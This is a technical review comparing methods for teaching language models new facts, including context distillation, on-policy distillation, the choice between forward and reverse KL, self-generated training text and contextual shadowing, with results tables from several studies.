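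This matters because small models often generate false continuations. Given a definition of NewJeans as a South Korean girl group formed by ADOR, GPT-Neo generated one continuation saying they debuted in November 2007 and another saying October 2012. Fine-tuning would train the model on both dates. Distillation uses the continuation only to determine where to compare the student's predictions with the teacher's, and it trains the student to match the teacher's whole distribution over possible years. If the teacher spreads its probability over several years, the student learns to do the same.

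To see which words the student learns most from, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured how much more probable each word of a continuation became when the definition was in the prompt. Words copied from the definition usually gained the most. Most other words changed little, but some became more probable because the definition made them easier to guess, such as "Dhaka" after a mention of Bangladesh. The student therefore learns mostly the definition's content and some of its more obvious implications. Distillation also made the definition sentence more probable, although the student never trained on it.

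### Results on new entities

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Entity Inferences is a set of hand-written multiple-choice questions. Onoe and colleagues had found that fine-tuning worked well on these questions but damaged answers about other entities. ECBD (Entity Cloze by Date) supplied the Wikipedia sentences in that study. Padmanabhan and colleagues used its 2022 edition, which has 1,000 examples about 153 entities. The definition contains the answer in only 29 examples.

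| Method | Entity Inferences, GPT-Neo | Same test on other entities | ECBD perplexity, GPT-Neo | ECBD perplexity, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1% | 34.1% | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on definition and continuations | 66.5% | 28.8% | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 26.0 | 8.0 |
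| Distillation, GPT-3.5's continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 25.3 | 7.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 21.9 | 7.2 |

On Entity Inferences, the main benefit of distillation is that it reduced GPT-Neo's accuracy on other entities by less than 2 points, compared with about 16 for fine-tuning on the definition. When GPT-3.5 wrote the continuations, the student even did better than the same model with the definition in its prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had added information that the definition didn't contain. On GPT2-XL, which is similar in size to GPT-Neo, distillation with the model's own continuations reached 58.2%, below the 62.9% for fine-tuning on the definition.

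Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning is clearer on ECBD. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity by 9.1 points. Distillation achieved 63% of that improvement and fine-tuning 27%. For Llama-2, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, while distillation achieved more than half of the in-context improvement. Most of the benefit remained when the model wrote its own continuations, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model to write them. Distillation also helped with well-known entities such as SpaceX, which GPT-Neo had already learned about in pretraining. For these, it lowered perplexity from 37.0 to 34.5, while fine-tuning lowered it to 36.6 and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 31.7.

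In the baseline that fine-tunes on the continuations, the definition stayed in the prompt during training. The model could predict "Korean" from "Seoul" in the prompt, so there was little pressure to store the fact in its weights. The difference between 28.9 and 25.3 on ECBD could come from this as well as from the use of full distributions.

ECBD is also a weak test of propagation. One of its sentences says that the cause of the Mosquito Fire, a Californian wildfire, is still under "investigation", a word the model could guess for almost any recent wildfire. Lower perplexity shows that the model predicts text about the entity better, but it may have learned little more than what kind of thing the entity is. Neither dataset tests chains of facts like the one from Velling's birthplace to the currency used there.

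Padmanabhan and colleagues also distilled up to 150 definitions into one model at once. Perplexity stayed below its starting value, whereas editing more than 25 entities with MEMIT made it worse. The distillation worsened GPT-Neo's predictions about other entities, but not GPT2-XL's.

Distillation did worse on CounterFact, a benchmark of false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome". After distillation, GPT2-XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 79.3% of 150 cases, and in 68.0% when the prompt was a paraphrase. ROME achieved 100% and 95.3%. All the methods worsened answers about related subjects, such as the location of the Louvre. The model preferred the true answer in 22.8% of these cases after distillation and 13.8% after ROME, down from 53.7% before training.

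Padmanabhan and colleagues think that inserting blatantly false statements may do more damage than inserting true ones about new entities. The success rate may be low because the teacher, GPT2-XL, still gives Paris a high probability even with the false statement in its prompt, and the student learns to copy that. They didn't report how often the teacher gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, so this explanation is untested.

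### Does the fact attach to the name?

Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced either the definition or the continuations with those of other entities to find out what the student learns from. The table shows GPT-Neo's perplexity on ECBD.

| Definition in the teacher's prompt | Transfer set | Sentences about the entity | Sentences about other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 31.0 | 26.1 |
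| Another entity's | Correct | 33.6 | 25.8 |
| Correct | Random texts | 28.9 | 26.6 |
| Correct | Random texts with the entity's name in front | 26.7 | 25.7 |
| Correct | Correct | 25.3 | 25.6 |

When the teacher's prompt contained the wrong definition, training on the correct continuations left the student worse than before. With the correct definition in the prompt, even texts about ten unrelated entities lowered perplexity to 28.9, about as much as fine-tuning on the definition did. These texts contain no consequences of the definition, so what the student learned about the entity must have come from how the definition changed the teacher's predictions.

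Putting the entity's name in front of the same texts lowered perplexity to 26.7, three-quarters of the improvement from the correct texts. The random texts already contained the names of the entities they were written about, so having the right name seems to matter. The results for other entities support this. Training without the right name made the student slightly worse at predicting sentences about them, which suggests that some of the definition's content had spread to unrelated subjects. Adding the name eliminated this harm.

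These results are evidence against a narrow form of the prompt coverage hypothesis, under which the student improves only on sentences similar in content to those it trained on. They are consistent with the idea that training connects the definition to the name, but an experiment by Snell and colleagues shows why that connection may be weaker than it appears.

One experiment trained a student to perform one of four classification tasks depending on a number in its input, while the teacher received the full instructions. It then reassigned the numbers and trained the student again. In one version, each number appeared only with texts from its own task. The student's accuracy was 68% with the right number but also 61% with the wrong one, so it had mostly learned to choose the task from the kind of text. When every number appeared with texts from all four tasks, the kind of text no longer identified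 the task, and the student learned to use the number instead. Its accuracy was 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

In ordinary entity distillation, the name and the topic always occur together. A student trained on continuations about PitchCom, a wireless device for requesting pitches in baseball, could learn to apply the definition when it sees the name or when it sees any text about baseball. Putting the name in front of random texts removes the topic as a cue, but every text then has the same name, so the student could also improve by changing its predictions on all text, with or without the name. A stronger test would pair the same texts with many different names, each with its own definition, so that only a student that used the name could match the teacher.

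Even that test wouldn't show where the model stores the information. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, so their ablation can't show whether distillation changed the entity representation or made the last few layers promote words like "pitcher" and "inning" whenever "PitchCom" appears earlier in the text.

### Distilling whole documents

Most new information comes in texts longer than a one-sentence definition. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to documents by using questions and answers as the transfer set. Given a passage, the model writes questions about it and answers them. The teacher then receives the passage, question and answer, while the student receives only the question and answer. The loss is again the forward KL, averaged over the answer tokens.

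The experiments used four collections of about 200 passages each, with 1,000 test questions per collection. For each test question, the model generated 30 training questions from the passages, or about 150 per passage. The fine-tuning baseline used the same training questions with the model's answers as fixed targets. The other baseline was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt of the unmodified model. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers that a language model judged correct.

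| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |
| Distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| RAG | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |

Training on the raw passages, without questions, gave scores between 31% and 63%. Distillation came close to RAG on all four collections. But RAG sometimes retrieves the wrong passages, so its score probably understates how well the model could do with the right passage in its prompt.

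These experiments compare distillation with fine-tuning more fairly than the ECBD results do, because neither student had the passage in its prompt. They also support the idea that distillation works even when the training text is bad. Kujanpää and colleagues varied how randomly the model sampled its training answers. More random answers contain more errors, and training on them lowered fine-tuning's accuracy on all four collections, from 69.8% to 64.1% on Reddit, but slightly raised distillation's accuracy on all four. When both methods used the less random answers, distillation was still 4 to 9 points ahead.

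But with 150 questions per passage, many of the training questions probably asked about the same facts as the test. More questions also improved the results. A version that generated 200 training questions per test question and used a specialised question-writing model reached 89.4% on the Amazon reviews. So these results show that distillation teaches stated facts well but give little evidence about consequences the training questions didn't cover.

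Kujanpää and colleagues' other benchmark, HotpotQA, comes closer to testing propagation. Its questions require information from two paragraphs, but each training question was about only one. Llama-3-8B answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 68.9% after fine-tuning, 73.7% after distillation and 79.5% with RAG. The distilled model could therefore often combine facts it had learned separately. This is better evidence of propagation than the single-passage results, although the models answered in free text and may have written out the first fact before using it. The scores also don't show how many questions needed both paragraphs.

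Distillation's lead over fine-tuning was 4.8 points on HotpotQA and between 4.9 and 10.2 points on the single-passage collections. Kujanpää and colleagues interpret the HotpotQA result as "deeper assimilation of knowledge rather than superficial recall", but if distillation had a special benefit for combining facts, its lead should be larger on HotpotQA. A simpler explanation is that the student learned more of the individual facts and could then combine them about as well as a fine-tuned model could.

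Distillation also damaged other abilities less than fine-tuning did. On six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, average accuracy fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after distillation and to 31.9% after fine-tuning. Kujanpää and colleagues recovered most of distillation's loss by mixing in unrelated instructions, on which the student had to match the original model with no passage in either prompt. This raised the average to 37.2% and lowered accuracy on the new facts by at most 1.2 points, on the Amazon reviews.

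### Fixed text in newer work

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) samples the training text from the student. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) instead uses no generated text. Its method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), picks five sentences from a document. For each one, the teacher has all the preceding sentences in its prompt and the student has none. The student learns to predict the sentence as if it had read the document up to that point.

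They compared DiSC with fine-tuning and the 2023 method on 5,000 synthetic news articles about changes to known entities. For each method, they chose the training run that scored best on questions about the articles without losing more than about 5 points on instruction following, mathematics or coding. Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.5% before training, 36.3% after fine-tuning, 32.1% with the 2023 method and 44.2% with DiSC. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.9% after fine-tuning, 35.8% with the 2023 method and 44.9% with DiSC. Across four models and two sets of documents, the 2023 method beat fine-tuning in only four of eight cases, so its clear advantage on ECBD didn't carry over consistently to newer models and longer texts.

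The questions about the news articles test whether a model answers with the new information rather than what it learned earlier, but not whether it can work out further consequences. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal also give no score for the models with the articles in the prompt. DiSC drops the rule about starting after the entity's name. If the chosen sentence is "The decision surprised investors", the student has to match a teacher whose input identifies the company, although the student's own input doesn't mention it. The student therefore can't link what it learns from the sentence to the company's name. The tests of general abilities might not reveal whether what it learns spreads to other companies instead.

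Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, include the in-context baseline that the DiSC experiments lack. They took 20 documents from each of two benchmarks, QASPER (questions about research papers on language processing) and BioASQ (questions about biomedical articles). They trained a separate model on each document, using 600 to 1,300 generated questions for each. Both benchmarks are scored from 0 to 1.

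| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, QASPER | Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | Qwen3-8B, QASPER | Qwen3-8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Distillation on a fixed set of answers | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Distillation on new teacher answers at each step | 0.515 | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
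| Document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

On Llama-3.1, ordinary fine-tuning did better than distillation on a fixed set of answers, the opposite of what Kujanpää and colleagues found on Llama-3. The two studies used different documents and training settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Flattening the distributions is unlikely to explain it, because Kujanpää and colleagues' method still beat fine-tuning on every collection without that step.

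Generating new teacher answers throughout training raised the distillation score in all four columns, probably because a fixed set repeats the same answers in every pass and shows the student less of what the teacher can infer from the document. Even then, distillation achieved only 47% to 60% of the improvement from putting the document in the prompt, about the same share as Padmanabhan and colleagues found on ECBD in 2023.

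## Does it help to distil on the student's own answers?

The methods in the previous section train the student on text fixed in advance or written by the teacher. In use, the student has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and these methods give it little practice at that. On-policy distillation trains the student on answers it has just written. This works well for skills and instructions, but the results for new facts conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from the choice between forward and reverse KL.

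### How the method works

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (OPCD) applies the idea to prompts. Suppose the context is "Mara Velling was born in Seoul". Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The student receives a question without the context, such as "Where was Mara Velling born?", and writes an answer. It might write "She was born in London".
2. The teacher receives the context, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position in that answer it gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "She was born in", it favours "Seoul".
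3. The loss compares the two models' distributions at each position, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower it.
4. The student answers the next questions with its updated weights.

For an answer y to a question x with context c, the loss is:

L = 1/|y| · Σₜ KL( p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

This is the reverse KL, which weights each term by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. It mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, rather than for missing likely ones. The argument for reverse KL is that a student that can't copy the teacher's whole distribution should concentrate its probability on a few good answers. OPCD also sums over only the student's 256 most probable tokens, so a new name outside that set adds nothing to the loss.

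None of the OPCD experiments inserts facts about a person, place or event. In the mathematics experiments, the context is general advice that the model drew from earlier problems, for example that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. Other experiments distil standing instructions for answering medical questions or recognising harmful content. The experiments closest to inserting new facts use two grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban. The researchers withheld some of the rules, and the context contains rules and strategies that the model inferred from playing.

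On these tasks, OPCD usually beat ordinary context distillation by a few points. In Frozen Lake, the student won 6.3% of games before training, 35.2% after ordinary distillation and 38.3% after OPCD. Both distilled students beat the 31.4% the student won with the context in its prompt, probably because they had also practised on extra games. The comparison can't separate the effect of using the student's own answers from the effect of changing the KL direction, because ordinary distillation uses the teacher's answers with forward KL, while OPCD uses the student's answers with reverse KL.

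### Why a new fact is harder

Suppose that, after "She was born in", the teacher gives "Seoul" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01. If all other answers count as a single alternative, the two divergences are:

Forward KL: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 ≈ 3.8 nats

Reverse KL: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.9) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.1) ≈ −0.05 + 2.27 ≈ 2.2 nats

Both losses are large, but almost all of the reverse KL comes from the 0.99 probability that the student gives to other cities. The teacher gives those cities about equally low probabilities, so moving probability from London to Paris hardly changes the loss, and the loss pushes the student only weakly towards Seoul.

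Cho and colleagues make this precise by working out how strongly reverse KL pushes up the raw score of a token a:

p_S(a) · [ KL(p_S ‖ p_T) − ln( p_S(a) / p_T(a) ) ]

For "Seoul", this is 0.01 × (2.2 + 4.5), or about 0.067. Forward KL pushes by the difference between the two probabilities, 0.89, which is about 13 times as strong. If the student started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, forward KL would push nearly 800 times as strongly as reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore weakest for the facts to which the student assigns the lowest probability, which are often the ones a developer wants to insert.

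The student also writes "Seoul" only once in a hundred tries. This does little harm when the answer is one word, because the loss compares the full distributions at that position whatever the student then writes. It does more harm when the answer is long, such as a serial number. If the student gets the first character wrong, the rest of the loss trains it to continue from a wrong beginning, so it has to learn the first character before it can be trained on the second with the correct first character in front of it.

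Cho and colleagues tested both problems with documents that listed 64 random codes, which no model could know in advance. On eight-digit codes, the student reached its maximum accuracy within 100 training steps with forward KL, but was still improving after 400 with reverse KL. This difference in speed depended little on who wrote the answers. With forward KL, training on the student's own answers worked for short codes, but recall collapsed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens. Training on the correct codes still worked at those lengths.

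The same happened with real documents. On QASPER, the questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.390 after on-policy distillation with reverse KL and 0.442 after distillation on fixed answers. On BioASQ it scored 0.324 and 0.399, and the gaps were larger for Qwen3-8B. Cho and colleagues then built a method that acts only where the teacher and student disagree strongly. At those positions, it draws the next token partly from the teacher and shifts the loss towards forward KL. This gave the best scores of any trained Llama model, 0.558 on QASPER and 0.486 on BioASQ, but both were still well below the in-context baseline.

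### Separating facts from skills

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial task that separates facts from skills. A fact is a table that assigns a random digit to each pair of digits, so the model has to memorise the entries. To combine 1234 with 5678, the model looks up 1 and 5, then 2 and 6, and so on, and writes the four results as one number. The skill is carrying out seven such operations in the right order. The operations form either a chain, where each one uses the result just before it, or a branching tree, where the model works out separate parts and has to return to earlier results to combine them.

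The student first learned 20 tables and how to work through chains. One teacher then learned five more tables, and another learned to solve trees using only the original 20. Tang and Yang distilled each teacher into a copy of the student, using the student's own answers and reverse KL.

Across four small models, the skill teacher's student solved an average of 79.1% of trees with shapes it had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control student whose teacher had learned nothing extra. The knowledge teacher's student correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of chains made up entirely of such lookups. With 32 attempts, its score on single lookups rose only to 15.7%.

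Tang and Yang then varied the divergence and the source of the answers separately on two of the models. With the student's own answers, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on new lookups from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. With the teacher's answers and forward KL, accuracy was almost the same, at 54.1% and 93.0%. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' results, because a four-digit answer is too short for the student's early errors to matter much.

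Reverse KL had no clear advantage for the skill either. Qwen3-4B solved 76.8% of unseen trees after training with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. ToDi, a loss that mixes the two differently for each token, did better than both on each test, with 64.3% on new lookups and 86.4% on unseen trees.

The students' written working shows the two kinds of failure. After being distilled from the knowledge teacher with reverse KL, Qwen3-4B still wrote every step in the right format, passed each result to the next step and gave an answer, but it filled in wrong values, such as 0135 where the table gives 8135. With forward KL, it looked up the values correctly, but when Tang and Yang gave it a tree, it worked from left to right because its teacher had never learned to solve trees.

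The scoring probably understates how much the student learned about the facts. In the example above, three of the four digits are right, but the answer counts as wrong. Qwen3-4B scored about 11%, which is what a student would score if it got 58% of digits right and its errors were independent. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. On this estimate, reverse KL taught Qwen3-4B a good part of the new tables, but not enough to produce whole answers reliably.

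I'm also not convinced that weak gradients explain the whole result. Tang and Yang argue that a student that hasn't learned a fact gives the right answer a negligible probability. But a student that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits gives the right one about 0.1. If the teacher gives that digit 0.99, the formula above yields a push of 0.61, against 0.89 for forward KL. That gap is much smaller than in the Seoul example. The student may instead have learned to put high probability on wrong digits, or something else about the training may have held it back.

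Tang and Yang also fine-tuned a teacher on 809 real questions and answers about events of 2026, which raised its accuracy to 84.6%. When they distilled it into a student with reverse KL on the same questions, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher, by contrast, raised accuracy on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. Tang and Yang did not report forward KL on the real questions, so these results alone can't show that the student failed to improve because of the choice of divergence.

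### A method that did teach new facts

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found the opposite using their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which Qwen2.5-7B had not seen in pretraining, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. The student answers each question from memory, while the teacher has both the article and a correct answer in its prompt.

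The test included direct questions about details in the articles and indirect questions that depend on the new facts without mentioning them, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Under "lenient" scoring, an incomplete answer counts as correct if nothing in it is wrong.

| Method | Direct, strict | Direct, lenient | Indirect |
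|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

SDFT almost reached the in-context baseline on indirect questions, which is unusually good evidence of propagation. Fine-tuning on the same questions scored 18 points lower, so the choice of training questions can't explain SDFT's lead. But all the new knowledge was about nine disasters from one year. A student could do well on a question about aid in 2025 by learning to bring up those nine events whenever it is asked about recent disasters. The indirect questions also leave out the events' names, so they don't test whether the facts are attached to those names.

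### Why the results conflict

The table compares on-policy distillation in the three studies that tested it on real facts.

| Study | Where the teacher gets the facts | Divergence | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang, events of 2026 | Fine-tuning on the answers | Reverse KL | 11.3% → 9.6% |
| Cho and colleagues, research papers, Llama-3.1 | Document in its prompt | Reverse KL | 0.148 → 0.390 |
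| Shenfeld and colleagues, disasters of 2025 | Article and answer in its prompt | Forward KL | 0% → 89% |

The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but add that forward KL worked best in practice. Their success is therefore compatible with Tang and Yang's results, which also improved greatly with forward KL. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two divergences on real news, with a student that trains on the correct answers instead of its own. Switching from forward to reverse KL lowered the student's accuracy on questions about events after the models' training.

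The teacher's prompt matters too. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher only the article, strict accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, below the 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Giving it only the answer lowered accuracy further. Zhu and colleagues' news data consists of questions and answers, which may help explain why they concluded that SDFT is ineffective in unfamiliar domains. Their version of SDFT may also have had unsuitable settings, since it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 52.6% before training to 35.1%.

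It's less clear that the student's own answers contributed to SDFT's success with facts. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the student's answers than with a fixed set of the teacher's answers, but they tested this on tool use. On facts, Tang and Yang found no benefit from using the student's answers, and Cho and colleagues found that long ones did harm.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, compared 1,200 training runs that varied the divergence, the source of the answers and how the teacher changes during training. Their tasks were skills and conventions. The divergence affected accuracy least of the three, probably because a student learning a skill already gives the right tokens a reasonable probability. Using the teacher's answers added a median of 8 points when the task contradicted the model's habits, as in arithmetic in base nine, and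 little otherwise. Teaching a model a statement that contradicts its beliefs, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, might also require the teacher's answers, but Zuin and colleagues didn't test facts.

Studies disagree about whether the teacher should stay frozen while the student trains. In the OPCD experiments, the student solved 53.9% of Sokoban puzzles with a frozen teacher but 18.8% when the teacher changed along with it. Shenfeld and colleagues got better results when the teacher followed the student slowly than when it stayed frozen. Zuin and colleagues found that accuracy rises as the teacher follows faster, up to a rate that depends on the task and model, and then falls, which reconciles the two results.

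### Showing the context again

If a student has absorbed its context, putting the context back into its prompt should make no difference, or might help a little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this using the OPCD code and the same kinds of task. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task when they put the context back.

One of the clearest cases is Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. Before training, it answered 60.0% correctly, or 73.2% with the instructions in its prompt. After distillation, it answered 74.8% correctly without the instructions but only 65.3% with them, and adding them made 15.7% of its correct answers wrong. In Frozen Lake, one student lost 41.2% of the games it had won without hints when the hints were returned. That figure probably overstates the harm because, unlike in the medical test, the model chose its moves partly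 at random and might have lost some of those games on a second try anyway.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which constrains only what the student does without the context. Training changes weights that the student also uses with the context, so its behaviour there can change too. They added a term that trains the student to give the same answers with the context as without it. This lowered the rate of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, including a drop from 15.7% to 1.6% in the medical example. But the term can also remove the benefit of having the context. One Frozen Lake student had won 86.5% of games with the hints and 73.4% without them, and adding the term lowered its win rate with the hints to 70.1%. All these results come from a single training run per combination.

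This suggests a possible form of prompt coverage, in which the student learns what to do when the context is missing but doesn't treat the context as something it already knows. The same may not happen with a fact, because an instruction might have too strong an effect when a model follows it twice, while reading a birthplace twice doesn't change it. A developer could check by putting "Mara Velling was born in Seoul" back into the trained model's prompt and asking about the currency or dialling code of her country of birth. Search systems often add such sentences to a prompt, so a drop in accuracy would matter in practice.

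## What happens when a model trains on implications it wrote itself?

A model can turn a new fact into training text by reading a passage and writing down what follows from it, or by writing questions about the passage and answering them. The developer then removes the passage and fine-tunes the model on what it wrote, using the ordinary next-token loss. This is simpler than distillation because training needs no teacher and no matching of probability distributions, but any detail the model invents becomes a training target.

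DCT follows the same outline but adds a step that rejects inconsistent statements. The more recent methods leave that step out and rely on large amounts of generated text, better prompts, or a reward for text that proves useful in training.

### Invented news and its consequences

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible but invented news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events, each with five multiple-choice questions. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Another item reports that Puerto Rico has become the 51st US state. One of its questions asks which states have two-word names that don't contain "New", "North", "South" or "West". Finding the answer, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, requires combining the news with the names of the other states.

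Other questions are closer to recall. For example, after reading that Andres Patel has become the fastest man over 100 metres, the model only has to name the fastest man.

The experiments used six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With the news in the prompt, models with at least 3 billion parameters answered most questions correctly, while the two smallest often failed. Plain fine-tuning trained each model to recite the news when a user asked about its topic. After this training, the larger models answered far fewer questions correctly than they did with the news in the prompt. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, for example, answered the question about state names with Rhode Island, West Virginia and New Hampshire, missing Puerto Rico and including two names that the question excluded.

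Park and colleagues then compared three ways for the model to write its own training text, with 1,024 training conversations per news item:

- Paraphrases: the model rewords the news ten times in a row, in a different style each time.
- Implications: the model writes paragraphs about what the news means and what might follow from it.
- Self-QA: the model writes ten questions about the news. In a separate conversation, it answers each one with the news in its prompt, writing out its reasoning as if it already knew the news.

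Self-QA closed more of the gap to the in-context baseline than the other methods did. It closed nearly all of the gap in mathematics and coding for the larger models, but less in the other three subjects. On the 14-billion-parameter model, implications also helped considerably, while paraphrases had little effect.

Self-QA may work well in mathematics because the model practises using the definition. If it has worked out the addiplication of 5 and 2 during training, it only needs to apply the same procedure to new numbers to find the addiplication of 3 and 4. This is useful, but it is a much smaller step than inferring from a person's birthplace which currency is used there.

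The format of the training text probably helped too. The test requires reasoning followed by an answer, and Self-QA answers have the same format, whereas plain fine-tuning teaches the model to recite a news item. Park and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, but they note that accuracy after plain fine-tuning almost always fell to zero by the end of training. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so these models must have stopped giving usable answers. Some of Self-QA's advantage may therefore come from preserving the model's ability to answer questions.

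*Autolearn* (2026) also found that question-and-answer text teaches unfamiliar facts better than raw text but causes some forgetting. On a question about keratin that the model could already answer, accuracy was 78% after training on questions and answers and 90% after training on raw text.

### Contextual shadowing

Park and colleagues also tested keeping the news in the training text. They put a short exchange containing the news before each of the same generated paraphrases, implications and answers. The models then learned almost nothing, regardless of their size or which kind of text they trained on, an effect Park and colleagues call contextual shadowing.

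They think the cause is that the news makes the answer easy to predict. Suppose a training answer ends with "won", the currency of Mara Velling's country of birth. Without the news, the model might give "won" a probability of 0.02. With "Mara Velling was born in Seoul" a few lines earlier, it might give it 0.95. Fine-tuning raises the correct word's score in proportion to one minus its probability:

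Without the news: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

With the news: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

The training signal is about 20 times weaker when the news is present. The model can also satisfy the remaining signal by getting better at reading the earlier exchange, which doesn't help once that exchange is gone.

This explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues didn't test it directly. A direct test could keep the news in the text but prevent the answer tokens from attending to it. If the explanation is right, learning should recover.

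Another possible contributor is that a model retrieves a fact most easily in an internal state like the one in which it learned it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on sentences such as "The capital of X is Y" while shifting its internal state towards the state produced by a different wording, "Capital of X:". They then removed the shift and tested the model on a third wording, "The capital of X:". It gave the right capital 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after a random shift. A model that always learns about Velling with the news in its context might have similar trouble retrieving what it learned when the news is missing, although this experiment didn't involve a news prefix.

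Contextual shadowing matters for ordinary documents because textbooks and scientific papers often define a term early and use it later. If a developer fine-tunes a model on the whole document, the definition may keep the model from learning much from the later passages. Shadowing could also explain why Padmanabhan and colleagues gained so little from fine-tuning on continuations with the definition still in the prompt. DiSC avoids the problem by hiding the preceding sentences.

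Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using information in its prompt. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, accuracy with the news in the prompt fell at some point as the model learned to answer without it, though it often recovered with longer training. An in-context baseline measured on the fine-tuned model could therefore be too low, so it is better to measure it on the model before fine-tuning.

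### Rewarding text that teaches well

Park and colleagues chose the prompts by hand. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trained the model to write more useful text. Their method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. For a passage C with a set of questions τ, the model writes a text SE, and the developer computes:

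θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

r = accuracy of the model with weights θ′ on τ, without C in the prompt

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, and r is the reward. A text gets a high reward if a model trained on it can answer questions about the passage.

In each round, the model writes five texts for each of 50 passages. The developer fine-tunes three copies of the model on each text and averages their scores, which takes 750 short training runs. The best-scoring text for each passage then becomes a training example for the model that wrote it. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds, and each took about six hours on two high-end processors. They had also tried more standard reinforcement learning algorithms but found them unstable.

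In the tests, Qwen2.5-7B trained on 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, either one passage at a time or all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's implications after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

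Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points in the single-passage test and made a small model's text about as useful for training as text from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much, because with 974 questions the standard error of each score is at least 1.6 points.

### Recall or inference?

These scores measure recall of the passage more than propagation. Every SQuAD answer is a segment of the passage, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SPA*, so the passages contain the answers to all 974 questions. A question on a passage about Velling might be about where she was born, but not about which currency people use there. Some questions require light inference, such as connecting two sentences, but Zweiger and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

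Not all of the implications are consequences. Zweiger and colleagues include "restatements of the original passage" among them, and restatements may be the most useful kind of text for this test. Their comparison of prompts supports this.

| What the prompt asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
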